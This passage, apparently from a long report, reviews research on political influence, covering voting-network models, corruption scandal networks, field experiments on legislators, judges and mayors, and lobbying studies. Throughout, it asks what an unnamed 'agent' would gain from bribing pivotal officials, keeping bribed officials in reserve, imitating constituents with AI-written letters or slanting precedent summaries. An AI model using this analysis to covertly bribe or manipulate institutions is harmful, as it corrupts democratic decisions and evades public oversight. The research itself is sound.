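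Checks can also slow down corrections. If a rule needs three two-month reviews in sequence, officials who discover a mistake need six months to fix it, compared with two if the reviews are simultaneous. An agent that has already inserted a clause it wants benefits from the delay. Duplicate offices also take up the time and money of the people they regulate. Xiong, Wang and colleagues, in *Bureaucratic redundancy and administrative burden*, studied partnerships between government and private contractors in China and found that redundancy raised contractors' compliance costs, though the relationship was not linear. A large company can probably afford such costs more easily than a small rival.

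The political scientist Herman Finer argued in 1941 that democratic government depends on clear lines of command, according to *The Challenge of Multiple Accountability*. If three offices could have stopped a bad contract, each can blame the other two, and an official who expects to escape blame is easier to sway. But this effect has to be large to outweigh the protection that extra reviewers add. If the agent has a 10% chance of swaying a single reviewer, three independent reviewers are still better than one unless sharing the blame raises the chance of swaying each of them above 46%. If a fifth of their failures come from a shared source, that threshold drops to about 37%.

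An agent can also build redundancy. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2018) simulated attacks on linked networks in *Optimization of robustness of interdependent network controllability by redundant design* and found that backup nodes and links made control more robust. Suppose a plan depends on three officials for a year, and the agent has a 20% chance of losing each. All three stay in place only 51% of the time. With a spare for each, the plan survives 88% of the time but requires six officials. Officials and spares can still all be lost to a single cause. If one intermediary pays all six, an investigator who finds the intermediary's accounts can expose them all.

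## Measurements of influence in voting and cosponsorship records

So far, the degree to which officials depend on one another has been an assumed number, such as a fifth of failures being shared. Some researchers have tried to estimate it from the records of real institutions. Courts publish how each judge voted, legislatures publish roll calls, and many parliaments list the members who cosponsored each bill by signing it in support. If these records revealed who influences whom, an agent could use them to find the smallest group whose change of position would lead everyone else to change theirs.

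Researchers rely on voting and cosponsorship records because they can't easily observe relationships between politicians. *Detecting coalitions by optimally partitioning signed networks of political collaboration* points out that politicians have little time for surveys and good reasons to conceal who their real allies are.

### Two justices and ten senators

Irfan and Ortiz (2018), in *On Influence, Stable Behavior, and the Most Influential Individuals in Networks*, treat voting as a game in which members respond to each other. Each member has a threshold and gives every colleague a weight, which may be negative. The member adds up the weights of the colleagues who vote yes, subtracts the weights of those who vote no, and votes yes if the result exceeds the threshold. An outcome is stable if no member would switch, given how everyone else votes. Irfan and Ortiz look for the smallest set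 of members whose votes leave the desired outcome as the only stable one.

For the US Supreme Court, the analysis used 971 votes by the nine justices who served together from 1994 to 2004. The weights came from logistic regression, which predicted each justice's vote from the votes of the other eight. The largest weight was from Antonin Scalia to Clarence Thomas. Two justices, either Scalia or Thomas and any one of the four liberals, were enough to ensure a unanimous yes.

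In these data, "yes" means that a justice voted with the majority, whichever side won, so a unanimous yes is any 9–0 decision. The two justices therefore determine whether the Court is unanimous, but not which side wins.

The game also fits the votes less well than it seems to. Of the 971 votes, 589 are stable outcomes of the game, but 438 of those were unanimous, and in another 85 the same five justices outvoted the same four. The game reproduces only 66 of the other 448 votes.

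In the Senate data, a yes is an actual yes vote. Irfan and Ortiz found these sets:

| Senate | Outcome | Senators in the set |
|---|---|---|
| 1989–1991 | Everyone votes yes | 5 |
| 2007–2009 | Everyone votes yes | 6 |
| 2011–2012 | Everyone votes yes | 10 |
| 2011–2012 | Everyone votes no | 10 |
| 2007–2009 | At least 60 vote yes, including most Democrats | 3 |
| 2007–2009 | Fewer than 60 vote yes, though most Democrats do | 4 |

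They interpret the rise from six to ten as a sign of polarisation, because a more divided Senate needs a broader group to lead it to consensus. The comparison is rough because the votes for the last Senate cover only about 15 months and their method isn't guaranteed to find the smallest set, although they verified that five was the minimum for 1989–1991.

### Why moving the set may not move the others

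Suppose a junior senator always votes the same way as the party leader, and the leader could vote either way but isn't influenced by anyone. In the only stable outcomes, both vote yes or both vote no. If the junior senator votes yes in a stable outcome, the leader must be voting yes too, so by Irfan and Ortiz's definition the junior senator alone counts as a most influential set. But an agent that bribes the junior senator gets only one vote, because the junior senator's vote doesn't affect the leader's.

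The definition therefore picks out members whose votes predict how others vote, even if they have no influence. For 2007–2009, the four senators it identifies as able to block a bill are John McCain, Mitch McConnell, Tom Coburn and Kay Bailey Hutchison. McConnell led the Senate Republicans. When he and the other three all oppose a bill that most Democrats want, their party has probably decided to oppose it, and the four votes result from that decision. An agent that secretly bought those votes would turn other Republicans against the bill only to the extent that they follow McConnell.

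A simulation by Irfan and Ortiz shows how large the gap can be, although they ran it to compare algorithms. They started with all 100 senators voting no, forced a few to vote yes and let the rest respond until nobody wanted to change their vote. No group of three, including the three senators in the table, produced 60 yes votes. Of the roughly 3.9 million possible groups of four, 1,189 did. In 536 of those, at least one forced senator would have gone back to voting no if released, so an agent would have to keep up the pressure.

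Even the successful groups of four would work in the real Senate only if the estimated weights measured how senators respond to each other. The regression can't show that they do, because it would produce similar weights if the senators merely tended to agree.

### How sensitive outcomes are to each member

In *Sensitivity of collective outcomes identifies pivotal components* (2020), Lee, Katz and colleagues ask how much the pattern of outcomes would change if one member voted slightly differently. They fit the simplest statistical model that reproduces how often each pair of members agrees, then calculate how the mix of 9–0, 8–1 and closer decisions changes when a tiny share of one member's votes is replaced with copies of another's.

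In the method's first test, on an imaginary group of seven, six members voted at random and the seventh always joined the majority. The seventh had a sensitivity score of 0.70, and the others had 0.05 each. In 909 Supreme Court votes from 1994 to 2005, no justice stood out in this way. Clarence Thomas, Stephen Breyer and William Rehnquist scored highest. Anthony Kennedy and Sandra Day O'Connor, whom commentators regarded as the swing votes, scored lower, even though their votes were good predictors of the result.

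The same difference between predicting and changing an outcome appeared in the California State Assembly, which Lee and colleagues divided into nine blocs by ideology. In the 1999–2000 session, two blocs predicted the majority's position almost equally well, but one was the most pivotal in the chamber and the other had a score of only 0.02. The most pivotal bloc was Republican, although Democrats held the majority, and its score depended on a few votes.

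An agent that wants to win one closely divided case would still have reason to approach Kennedy or O'Connor. The scores measure changes in the size of majorities, not in which side wins, so a justice can score highly by turning 9–0 decisions into 8–1. The calculation also holds the other justices' rates of agreement with each other fixed, so it shows how much the totals would shift if one justice changed, but not whether any colleague would follow.

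Lee and colleagues compare pivotal members to knobs that could push an institution out of its usual pattern. For courts, they suggest that the real knobs might be lobbying, the choice of which cases to bring, and amicus briefs, which are arguments filed by non-parties. They did not test any of these. Briefs and case selection are also poorly suited to influencing one justice at a time. All nine justices receive the same brief and hear the same case, so in control theory each brief or case would count as a single input to all nine.

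Lee and colleagues say in a note that the recorded votes already include the effects of past briefs and lobbying. Their scores could predict the effect of a new campaign only if the justices kept agreeing with each other at the same rates after it began.

### Why members vote alike

Two judges can agree most of the time without influencing each other. Suppose the law favours the plaintiff in half of their cases, and each judge votes for the plaintiff in 90% of those cases and 10% of the others. They never discuss their cases, yet they agree in 82% of them, compared with 50% if they had tossed coins. A model fitted to their votes would assign each judge a strong influence on the other. But if an agent bribed the first judge to vote for every plaintiff, the second would vote as before.

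The votes of Scalia and Thomas illustrate this problem. Both interpreted the Constitution by its original meaning, so they would often have reached the same answer even on separate courts. Scalia may also have persuaded Thomas. Their votes fit either explanation, but an agent could gain Thomas's vote by changing Scalia's mind only if Scalia influenced Thomas.

Party orders also make votes correlate among legislators who don't influence each other. If a leader tells 40 members to vote yes, each member's vote predicts the other 39, but a member who rebels doesn't change anyone else's vote. An agent would have to influence the leader, whose vote may look like any other in the data.

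The estimates also depend on what comes to a vote. The Supreme Court picks its cases, and legislative leaders usually avoid votes they expect to lose. A Senate leader who brings up only bills with broad support makes senators look more alike than they are. If the leader starts bringing up divisive bills, the estimated weights will change even though no senator has gained or lost influence. An agent that controls the agenda will therefore change the voting patterns on which it based its plan.

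Computer simulations can test measures of influence, because the researcher knows who influences whom. Toupance, Lefèvre and Chopard (2019), in *Controllability of the Voter Model*, simulated agents who tend to adopt the majority opinion among their neighbours. They ranked the agents' influence by forcing one agent's opinion and measuring how the others changed, then tried to recover the same ranking from observation alone. Observation worked well when the agents had just started to interact. Once opinions had settled into their usual fluctuations, some agents with little influence scored highly because they had an influential neighbour. Measurements from voting records may have the same problem, since most of these records come from institutions that settled into their habits long ago.

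Toupance and colleagues also calculated how far real influence travels. In one version, the agents stand in a line, each looks only at itself and the agent before it, and the researcher fixes the first agent's opinion. The first agent's influence falls to about a third after 25 agents if agents go against what they see 1% of the time, and after two or three if they do so 10% of the time.

Timing can help separate influence from agreement, since nobody can follow a vote that hasn't happened yet. Malang, Brandenberger and Leifeld (2017), in *Networks and Social Influence in European Legislative Politics*, studied national parliaments' objections to European Commission proposals without the usual assumption that each parliament decides independently. But if one parliament objects a week after another, it may have followed the first or taken longer to reach the same view. Field experiments provide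 better evidence by changing one person's information and observing the others.

### Cosponsorship and corruption

Cosponsoring is more voluntary than voting on a party's orders, so it may be better evidence of personal ties, but it is still ambiguous. According to *Party Comrades and Constituency Buddies* (2016), Alemán and Calvo found that legislators in Argentina and Chile were more likely to cosponsor together if they shared a party, a committee or an electoral district. Members also sign each other's bills as a trade, and Briatte includes this reciprocity in his models in *Network Patterns of Legislative Collaboration in Fifteen European Parliaments*. The link between cosponsorship and votes may also be weak. *Party Comrades and Constituency Buddies* reports that the political scientist James Fowler found only a weak positive connection between members' connectedness in the US Congress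 and how people voted.

Solimine (2020), in *Political corruption and the congestion of controllability in social networks*, used cosponsorship networks from European parliaments to test whether corruption makes a legislature harder to control. He counted driver nodes, the members who must each receive a separate signal for an agent to control everyone, and found that their number rises with corruption. He argues that members who expect bribes compete for positions of influence over others to make themselves worth bribing, so fewer are willing to follow. He calls this result "hierarchical congestion".

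If Solimine is right, corruption partly limits itself, because when many members can be bribed, each of them controls fewer others. But the number of driver nodes could also rise without any competition for bribes. Members of a corrupt parliament might cosponsor less because they distrust each other or because a scandal has split the parties, and networks with fewer links need more driver nodes. In Solimine's simulations, the cost of forming links affected controllability more than anything else.

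Solimine accounts for lasting differences between countries, which matter because the networks of countries such as Austria and Sweden differ quite a lot in structure. The result is causal only if nothing else that affects cosponsorship changed within a country at the same time as corruption. Like any count of driver nodes, his depends on the assumption that opinions don't drift back by themselves, and it measures how many nodes full control requires, though few lobbies need full control.

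### Whether donors pay for connections

Battaglini and Patacchini avoid some of these problems by looking at donors instead of votes. They found that business political action committees, which collect and distribute campaign donations, give more to members of Congress with well-connected friends. This could be because powerful members attract both friends and money, but the pattern remained after they accounted for seniority, committee chairmanships, seats on the most important committees, party, ideology and the closeness of each member's last election.

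Their stronger test uses ties between members who attended the same university. Those ties usually date from long before the members entered Congress, so donations can't have created them. The result shows that donors pay for influence over colleagues only if a shared university doesn't attract money in some other way. It might if members who attended a few large universities also have more classmates who run companies and recommend those members to their firms' political action committees.

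Even donors who deliberately pay for connections could be wrong about what those connections achieve. Battaglini and Patacchini cite a 2014 study by Cohen and Malloy that found personal ties affected Senate votes after allowing for ideology. That finding makes the donors' strategy plausible, but an agent can't infer from it how many extra votes it would gain by paying a well-connected member.

### How many people take part in a scandal

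Corruption cases give a more direct count of the people involved in improper influence. In *The dynamical structure of political corruption networks*, Ribeiro, Alves and colleagues (2018) collected press reports on 65 Brazilian scandals and linked everyone who appeared in the same scandal. They concluded that corruption runs in small groups that "rarely comprise more than eight people". This is misleading, because eight is closer to the average than to an upper limit. On the curve they fitted, more than a third of scandals would involve more than eight people.

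Martins, da Cunha and colleagues added a larger set of Spanish scandals in *Universality of political corruption networks* (2022). Prates, Pessa and colleagues reanalysed the data from both countries in *Bipartite structure and dynamics of political corruption networks* (2026).

| | Brazil, 1987–2014 | Spain, 1989–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Scandals | 65 | 437 |
| People named | 404 | about 2,700 |
| Average number per scandal | 7.1 | 8.6 |
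| Scandals with more than ten people | 17% | 20% |
| Largest scandal | 47 | 64 |
| Repeat offenders per 100 people | about 14 | about 9 |

The two countries are strikingly similar, and all three studies suggest that larger groups are harder to manage and keep secret. A few repeat offenders connect most of the separate groups, and one person in the Spanish data took part in 24 cases. Martins and colleagues simulated how such networks grow and found that they split into isolated scandals if fewer than about 6.5% of people offend again. Prates and colleagues found that repeat offenders mostly work with new partners each time and tend to appear in small scandals, while first-timers fill the large ones.

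These counts cover only the schemes that journalists uncovered, which may be larger than the typical scheme because larger groups are more likely to be exposed. The count for a given scheme could also be too low, because investigators may miss some participants, or too high, because the press also names people whom no court has convicted, as Ribeiro and colleagues warn.

The average of seven or eight also doesn't measure how many officials an agent has to win over, because the people named in these scandals include contractors, brokers and party financiers as well as politicians and civil servants. A group of eight may contain only two or three people with the power to make decisions. Two or three may be enough to steer a building contract to a friend, but passing a law usually takes many more votes.

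## Field experiments on legislators, judges and officials

Field experiments come closer to showing whether changing one member's mind would change anyone else's, which voting records can't show. Researchers randomly choose which officials receive a letter, a briefing or a phone call, and compare them with officials who don't. Random assignment spreads party, ideology and friendships roughly evenly across the two groups, so a difference too large to be chance must come from the treatment. Most of these trials test a single form of influence. They differ in how close the measured outcome is to a binding decision, from an answered email to an adopted policy.

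### Replies and meetings

In 2020, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether state legislators reply as readily to letters from an AI system as to letters from people, though a reply doesn't commit a legislator to anything. They sent about 32,000 emails to more than 7,000 legislators on six issues, including guns and taxes, according to The New Republic's *Here's What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians*. Undergraduates wrote half of the emails, and GPT-3, then OpenAI's most advanced language model, wrote the rest after training on letters by students. Response rates differed by 2% overall, and not at all on three of the issues, according to Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*.

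The trial compared two kinds of letter and had no group of legislators who received neither, so it shows how easily an agent can imitate constituents but not what the letters achieve. In theory, legislators can infer from a large volume of mail that voters care about an issue, because writing takes effort. *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness* (2017), published before GPT-3 existed, points out that technology had already made it easy to send mail in volume. Newer models write better, so the gap in replies between the two kinds of letter has probably shrunk. Legislators who suspect this may also give less weight to all email, including genuine messages from constituents.

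A meeting takes more of an office's time than a reply. Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, worked with CREDO Action, a liberal advocacy group that wanted Congress to ban a chemical. The group emailed 191 members of the House of Representatives, all from one party, asking each to meet about a dozen of its local supporters. All the supporters had given money to political campaigns. The group described them as donors in its emails to 64 randomly chosen offices and as constituents in its emails to the other 127. The emails were otherwise identical.

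| Most senior person who agreed to meet | "Constituents" (127 offices) | "Donors" (64 offices) | Chance of so large a gap if the label had no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 3 (2.4%) | 5 (7.8%) | 7% |
| Chief of staff or higher | 3 (2.4%) | 8 (12.5%) | 0.6% |
| Legislative director, deputy chief of staff or higher | 7 (5.5%) | 12 (18.8%) | 0.5% |
| Anyone at all | 55 (43.3%) | 31 (48.4%) | 26% |

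The label made little difference to whether the group got a meeting, but it got them meetings with more senior people. The result is unlikely to be due to chance, though the exact ratios are based on a handful of meetings. The emails said only that the supporters had given to campaigns, not that they had given to the member in question. A donation may therefore help a donor get into offices that never received any of the money. Kalla and Broockman mention another possible reason for the result, that offices took the label as a sign that the group cared more about the bill.

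Access did not visibly increase support for the bill. Only nine of the legislators cosponsored it during the study, the same share of each group, and several of them had never answered the emails. The House did not vote on the bill. With so few cosponsors, the trial could have missed quite a large effect.

### Public support for a bill

*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) tested whether lobbyists' expertise changes the positions legislators take in public. The paper reports four experiments in two state legislatures between 2016 and 2018, with three lobbyists who already had good relationships there.

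The first of the four experiments took place in a Southern state, where a disabled veteran who had once interned in the legislature briefed members face to face on veterans' bills. The researchers counted the bills' cosponsors. The other three took place in a Northern state with a full-time, well-paid legislature. In two of these, a private college's lobbyist emailed members about funding for higher education and asked them to tweet their support. In the third, the president of a trade association of colleges did so. In the lobbyist's two trials, every member received the request, but only the treated members received a one-page research report.

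| Experiment | Members | Support without lobbying | Support with lobbying | Estimated effect, in percentage points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veteran, 2016 | 81 | 16.3% | 13.5% | −1.2 | 2.1 |
| College lobbyist, 2016 | 210 | 2.9% | 1.4% | −1.4 | 1.4 |
| College lobbyist, 2017 | 206 | 3.4% | 2.4% | −0.9 | 1.7 |
| Association president, 2018 | 196 | 0% | 0% | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The true effect probably lies within two standard errors of each estimate, so the veteran might have gained up to three points of support, on a base of 16%. The college lobbyist's emails might have gained one or two points, which would be a big rise from a base of 3%. We can learn very little from the last experiment, because nobody in either group tweeted.

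A staffer working for the legislature's Veterans' Caucus gave the veteran's information to a different set of members, and 26.7% of them supported the bills. Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators trust staff more than lobbyists. They may be right, but this trial is weak evidence. The staffer's group received, by chance, more than its share of two popular bills, and adjusting for this reduces the gain to 4.0 points, with a standard error of 3.1. An experiment in the same legislature the year before, in which a staffer's briefings raised cosponsorship by about five points, supports the conclusion better.

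The setting may matter too. According to Camp and colleagues, Grose and others found in 2022 that lobbying a legislator's staff over dinner changed the legislator's public position, but lobbying staff in the capitol building didn't. The dinners raised legislators' public support by 12 points, far more than the college lobbyist's emails could plausibly have done.

These null results cover ordinary members after the bills had been drafted. The college lobbyist insisted on contacting party leaders every time, so the researchers left those leaders out of the lottery. The last experiment also excluded chamber leaders and important committee leaders. A lobbyist may still achieve a good deal by helping one committee chair with a bill's wording, even if emailing 200 members achieves nothing.

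### Whether one member's support spreads

If briefed members persuade their colleagues, an agent needs to influence fewer members than the number of votes it needs. Zelizer, in *Is Position-Taking Contagious?*, tested for this persuasion in the Southern legislature, where most members shared a suite of offices with one or two colleagues they had chosen. A lottery decided which members received a briefing on each of 32 veterans' bills, and therefore also whose officemates received one. Because the briefings were assigned at random, if unbriefed members were more likely to cosponsor a bill when an officemate had been briefed on it, the officemate's influence would explain the difference.

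Zelizer summarised the result in *When one state legislator changes their position, expect others to follow* (2019). For every ten legislators whom a briefing wins over, he estimates, eight of their officemates follow. The detailed figures are less tidy. One version of the estimates, in Zelizer's *Supplementary Materials for “Is Position-Taking Contagious?”* (2018), gives these gains in cosponsorship, in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets:

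| Who received the briefing | Both experiments | First experiment only |
|---|---|---|
| The member but no officemate | 5.3 (1.9) | 4.3 (2.2) |
| An officemate but not the member | 3.6 (1.7) | 0.0 (1.9) |
| Both | 12.1 (2.9) | 10.5 (2.9) |

Briefing only the officemate had no measurable effect in the first experiment, so the evidence that support spreads to members who weren't briefed comes mostly from the second. That experiment appears to be the same trial that Camp and colleagues report as their experiment with the veteran. The "eight in ten" figure could easily be three in ten, or more than ten in ten.

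A member was much more likely to cosponsor when both officemates had a briefing, and the increase was larger than the sum of the increases from briefing either one alone. Across 100 two-person offices, briefing one member in each would produce about nine extra cosponsors, while briefing both would produce about 24. Taken at face value, the second briefing in an office adds more cosponsors than the first. An agent that briefed one member per office and relied on that member to persuade the other would therefore get less than half as many extra cosponsors from half as many briefings.

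Persuasion between officemates also took time. The session lasted about 14 weeks, and members received their briefings between weeks five and eight. The briefed members' support began to rise around week eight or nine, but their officemates' support didn't rise until week ten or even twelve. An agent that waited to see which officemates followed would have only a few weeks left to correct its plan.

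Zelizer said in the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise* that he personally met with about 75 legislators on behalf of a caucus. If the members trusted him because of the caucus, one caucus staffer can reach most of a chamber. However, the bills were easy to support. Many never came to a vote, and nearly all the others passed unanimously, so the extra cosponsors probably didn't change any outcomes.

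### Votes

Messages from constituents have had larger effects than lobbyists' briefings, and those effects were on actual votes. In a 2009 study, the political scientist Daniel Bergan randomised emails to New Hampshire legislators. According to *Writing Your Representatives*, an essay in favour of such campaigns, about three messages per legislator raised the share voting for a bill by 20 percentage points. Bergan and Rick Cole later ran a similar trial in Michigan with phone calls. Bergan (2015) reports in *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* that legislators who received at least one call were 11 to 12 percent more likely to support the bill, regardless of their party, their gender or how competitive their district was. Both results were statistically significant.

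The caller's identity may explain part of the contrast with lobbyists. Camp and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Yan in which calls from an interest group's staff did not make state legislators more likely to support its legislation, but there was some evidence that calls from constituents did. Unlike most lobbyists, who live in other districts, constituents can vote against the member.

An effect of 12 or 20 points can decide a close vote but not a lopsided one. In the 101-member chamber from the vote-buying example, 40 members supported a bill and it needed 11 more. Suppose constituents contact all 61 opponents and each switches independently with a probability of 12%. The expected gain is about seven votes, and the bill has an 11% chance of passing. If the probability is 20%, the expected gain is 12 votes, and the bill passes about 70% of the time. These estimates are generous, because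 firm opponents are probably harder to move than the average member and constituents on the other side can contact members too.

### Precedents that judges cite

Researchers can't ethically pressure judges at random, but they can change what judges find when they look something up. Between 2019 and 2020, law teachers and students wrote Wikipedia articles about 154 Irish Supreme Court decisions. In *User-Generated Content Shapes Judicial Reasoning*, Thompson, Luo and colleagues (2024) report that they published a random half of the articles and withheld the other 77. Ireland suited the experiment because Wikipedia had fewer than ten articles on Irish cases at the start. The researchers matched decisions by area of law, year, earlier citations and press coverage to make the two groups similar.

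Later judgments cited the cases with published Wikipedia articles more often. *Trial by Internet*, the 2022 version of the study by Thompson, Flanagan and colleagues, describes the increase as "equivalent to 25 per cent of pre-intervention levels", as quoted in Scottish Legal News' *Wikipedia articles influencing decision-making of Irish judges*. Wording from the articles also appeared in the judgments. A judge or clerk might have read the article, or a lawyer might have used it in a brief that the judge then followed. Thompson and colleagues found support for more than one route.

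The effect appeared only in the High Court, where many cases start and the workload is heavy. Thompson and colleagues found no statistically significant effect in the Court of Appeal or the Supreme Court. They suggest judges rely on Wikipedia when short of time. But the higher courts decide fewer cases, which makes an effect there harder to detect.

One article takes a law student a few days to write and can reach every lawyer and judge who searches for the case, which is unusually wide reach for that much work. They all read the same text, so the article is a single signal. Nobody made substantive changes to the 77 articles while the researchers were monitoring them, but these were honest summaries, and a slanted one might have attracted corrections. The trial also didn't test whether the articles changed who won. Judges may cite a precedent more often because it is easy to find, yet decide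 the case the same way. For an agent, drawing attention to a favourable precedent would matter most when existing precedents conflict and the judge hasn't yet chosen between them.

### Policies that mayors and cities adopt

A mayor can often adopt a small policy without anyone else's vote. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments that together covered 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In the first, mayors were willing to pay to learn the results of policy evaluations, and changed their beliefs after learning the results. They valued studies with larger samples more, but didn't care whether a study came from a rich or a poor country.

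The second experiment tested whether giving officials information changed policy. The researchers invited a random set of mayors to a session at the annual convention of the National Confederation of Municipalities. The session explained that letters reminding people to pay their taxes are cheap and effective, and officials left with a printed summary. Being told about the research raised the probability that a municipality used such letters by 10 percentage points. Columbia Business School's *Making academic research accessible can lead significant policy* reports this as a 33 percent increase, which implies that about 30 percent of municipalities would have used the letters anyway. The researchers measured the effect 15 to 24 months after the session, far later than most trials can.

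Mayors are easily persuaded to use reminder letters, since the letters bring in revenue and few people object to them. The same presentation would probably have had less effect for a policy that cost money or angered a local industry. Each municipality also made its own decision, so the 10 points mean that about ten more municipalities had the policy for every 100 told about it. In a legislature, ten extra supporters may not change the result of a vote.

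American cities were less responsive to evidence, even when it came from trials of their own letters. DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, followed up on 73 trials that 30 US cities had run with a national "nudge unit", a team that uses behavioural science to improve how governments communicate. The cities adopted the tested change in 27% of cases, or about 20 of the 73. The strength of the evidence was a weak predictor of which changes they adopted. Collins (2024), in *The illusion of evidence-based nudges*, points out that cities adopted 25% of the changes whose estimated effect was negative.

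The best predictor of adoption was whether the change altered a letter or email that the city already sent. Cities were less likely to adopt a new communication, even an electronic one that cost nothing extra to send. DellaVigna and colleagues therefore attribute the pattern mainly to inertia rather than cost. The researchers did not randomize adoption, so other differences between old and new communications could contribute. The departments had chosen to take part in the trials, yet they did not keep most of the changes afterwards. Experts the researchers surveyed had expected evidence to matter more.

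Inertia defeats most of an agent's new proposals, even welcome ones, without anyone opposing them. But it also tends to keep a clause in the standard letter or the annual form from year to year once it is there.

### Comparing effects from a reply to a policy

The outcomes run roughly from the least binding to the most binding.

| Outcome | What the officials received | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Reply to an email | A letter by GPT-3 instead of a student | 2% difference in response rates |
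| Meeting with a senior person | The word "donors" instead of "constituents" | 5.5% rises to 18.8% |
| Tweet in support | A lobbyist's research report | None detected, on a base of about 3% |
| Cosponsorship | A lobbyist's briefing | None detected, on a base of about 16% |
| Cosponsorship | A staffer's briefing | About 5 points |
| Citation in a judgment | A Wikipedia article on the precedent | About 25% more citations, in the High Court only |
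| Vote on a bill | Calls or emails from constituents | About 12 and 20 points |
| Adopted policy | A talk on research for mayors | 10 points |

The effects don't shrink steadily as the outcome moves from getting a reply to changing a policy, even though officials risk more at each step. But the rows aren't a fair test, because the treatment changes along with the outcome. The order might look quite different if lobbyists had made the calls in Michigan, or if constituents had sent the emails about college funding.

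Within a single campaign, effects should shrink at each stage, because each stage depends on the one before. Describing supporters as donors raised the share of senior meetings by 13 points. If one in five of those meetings changes a legislator's vote, the description would shift votes by less than three points. Kalla and Broockman's trial is consistent with this. It found a clear effect on meetings and no visible effect on cosponsors, although the trial was too small to rule one out.

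The table also lacks experimental evidence on the most binding outcome, whether a bill passes. In the trials of legislators, researchers randomised what happened to individual members and measured what those members did, but none randomised whether a bill passed. An effect on votes changes the law only when the result is close and the other side doesn't respond, and researchers can't tell from one roll call on one bill how the vote would have ended without the intervention.

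### Repeated and combined pressure

A fair comparison requires giving everyone in a trial's treatment group the same treatment. CREDO's staff sent two emails and then stopped, and they answered schedulers' questions from a list of approved replies. A lobbyist who wanted the meeting would have phoned, visited the office or found a mutual friend. In control terms, the trials measure open-loop influence, while a serious agent would watch each official's reaction and adjust.

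The average effect of fixed treatments can understate what an agent could achieve by adapting its tactics. Suppose a lobby has five tactics, of which four are useless and one raises support by 12 points. A lobby that picks a tactic at random for each legislator gains 2.4 points on average, while one that knows which tactic works gains all 12. If half of the legislators would vote yes anyway, detecting a 12-point effect four times out of five takes about 280 legislators in each group, more than most chambers contain. Lobbyists who learn only from votes face the same difficulty as researchers. They learn faster when an official tells them what would change the official's mind, and insiders can have such conversations much more easily than people who send letters.

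The trials offer little evidence on repeated contact. The college lobbyist contacted many of the same Northern legislators in two successive years, and Camp and colleagues found no sign that two rounds worked better than one. But the comparison rests on about nine supportive tweets, one of them from the group that got both rounds. Camp and colleagues also mention the "piranha problem", the statistical argument that many separate influences can't all have large and consistent effects on the same behaviour. If party leaders, donors, reporters and constituents each moved a member by 12 points, votes would swing far more than they do. The combined effect of several influences should therefore usually be smaller than the sum of their separate effects. The officemates who both received briefings are a single counterexample.

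Some effects would also fade if every group used the same tactics. CREDO had never before mentioned donations when it asked for meetings. If every group called its supporters donors, chiefs of staff would have no more time for meetings than before, and the label would no longer distinguish one group from another. A trial on a few dozen offices can't detect this, because other groups keep lobbying as usual.

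Trials are least informative about the most powerful people because random assignment requires many similar officials, and a legislature has only one speaker, one rules committee chair and one clerk who sets the calendar. Even a trial on the speakers of all 50 US states would have only 25 in each group, less than a tenth of the number needed to detect a 12-point effect.

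## Statistical studies of lobbyists, donors, media and advisers

Researchers cannot randomly assign a rich lobby, a friendly newspaper or a senator's former aide to half of a legislature, so they study influence that lasts for years by comparing cases in which somebody had a particular means of influence with cases in which nobody did. These studies cover more people and bigger decisions than the field experiments, but their results are easier to dispute because the cases may also differ in other ways.

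### Ninety-eight issues in Washington

Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009), in *Lobbying and Policy Change*, studied a random sample of the issues that lobbyists in Washington worked on between 1999 and 2002. Most accounts of lobbying start from a scandal or a famous bill, which makes lobbyists look more effective than they usually are. The researchers drew organisations from the reports that lobbyists must file by law, giving more weight to the most active, and asked a lobbyist at each one to name the last federal issue they had dealt with. The 98 issues ranged from trade with China to Medicaid payments for social workers in nursing facilities. The researchers treated everyone who wanted the same outcome as one side, added up each side's resources and followed each issue for about four years.

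Policy was unchanged on 68 of the 98 issues after two years and on 58 after four. Of the 40 issues where policy had changed by then, the change was significant on 27 and modest on 13.

The side with more resources won about as often as a coin toss would predict:

| Resource | Issues compared | How often the side with more of it got its way |
|---|---|---|
| Allies among committee leaders or senior agency officials | 55 | 56% |
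| Former officials working as its lobbyists | 40 | 55% |
| Spending on lobbying | 64 | 52% |
| Campaign contributions | 64 | 47% |
| Allies among party leaders or in the White House | 31 | 45% |

Baumgartner and colleagues argue that if money bought influence, the richer side should win 80% of the time, or at least 60%. The data clearly rule out 80%. But with 64 issues, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points, so the side that spent more on lobbying could have had a true win rate of 60% without the study detecting its advantage.

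Resources may matter more than they appear to in these numbers, because rivals respond to each other. Lobbies spend most when they feel threatened, and a strong push from one side brings out opponents. If each side keeps spending until its chances are even again, money will seem to have no effect in the data, even though neither side could safely stop. Rich and poor groups also often work together. In a dispute over generic AIDS drugs for Africa, the drug industry's trade association faced ACT UP, an activist group with no lobbyists and, by its own account, no paid staff. But ACT UP had many allies, so the two sides were much closer in resources than the two groups were.

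Only 19 of the 98 issues had a large gap in resources between the sides. Baumgartner and colleagues conclude that the wealthy side tends to win in such cases, but the evidence is mixed. The side seeking change had far more resources on 12 issues and got some change on five (42%). Policy changed on 41% of all 98 issues, so the advantage made no visible difference. Richer defenders of existing policy did better, winning on six of the other seven issues.

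In a fuller analysis, the researchers compared sides at the 20th and 80th percentiles of relative resources, holding government allies and opponents constant. Over two years, greater resources raised the chance of complete success for defenders of existing policy from 76% to 94%, and the chance that challengers would get at least some change from 17% to 32%. After four years, the benefit was weaker for defenders and had disappeared for challengers. An agent that wants to delay a decision can therefore expect more from its money than one that wants a lasting change.

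The main objection is that existing policy already reflects earlier lobbying. At the time of the study, US banks earned fees on student loans that the federal government guaranteed, and they kept this arrangement through one Congress after another. A study that starts in 1999 counts each year without change as a successful defence, but misses the influence that created the policy. The data are also old. *“Lobbying and Policy Change” 20 years later*, by Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues, revisits the same issues to check whether the sides that won then are still winning.

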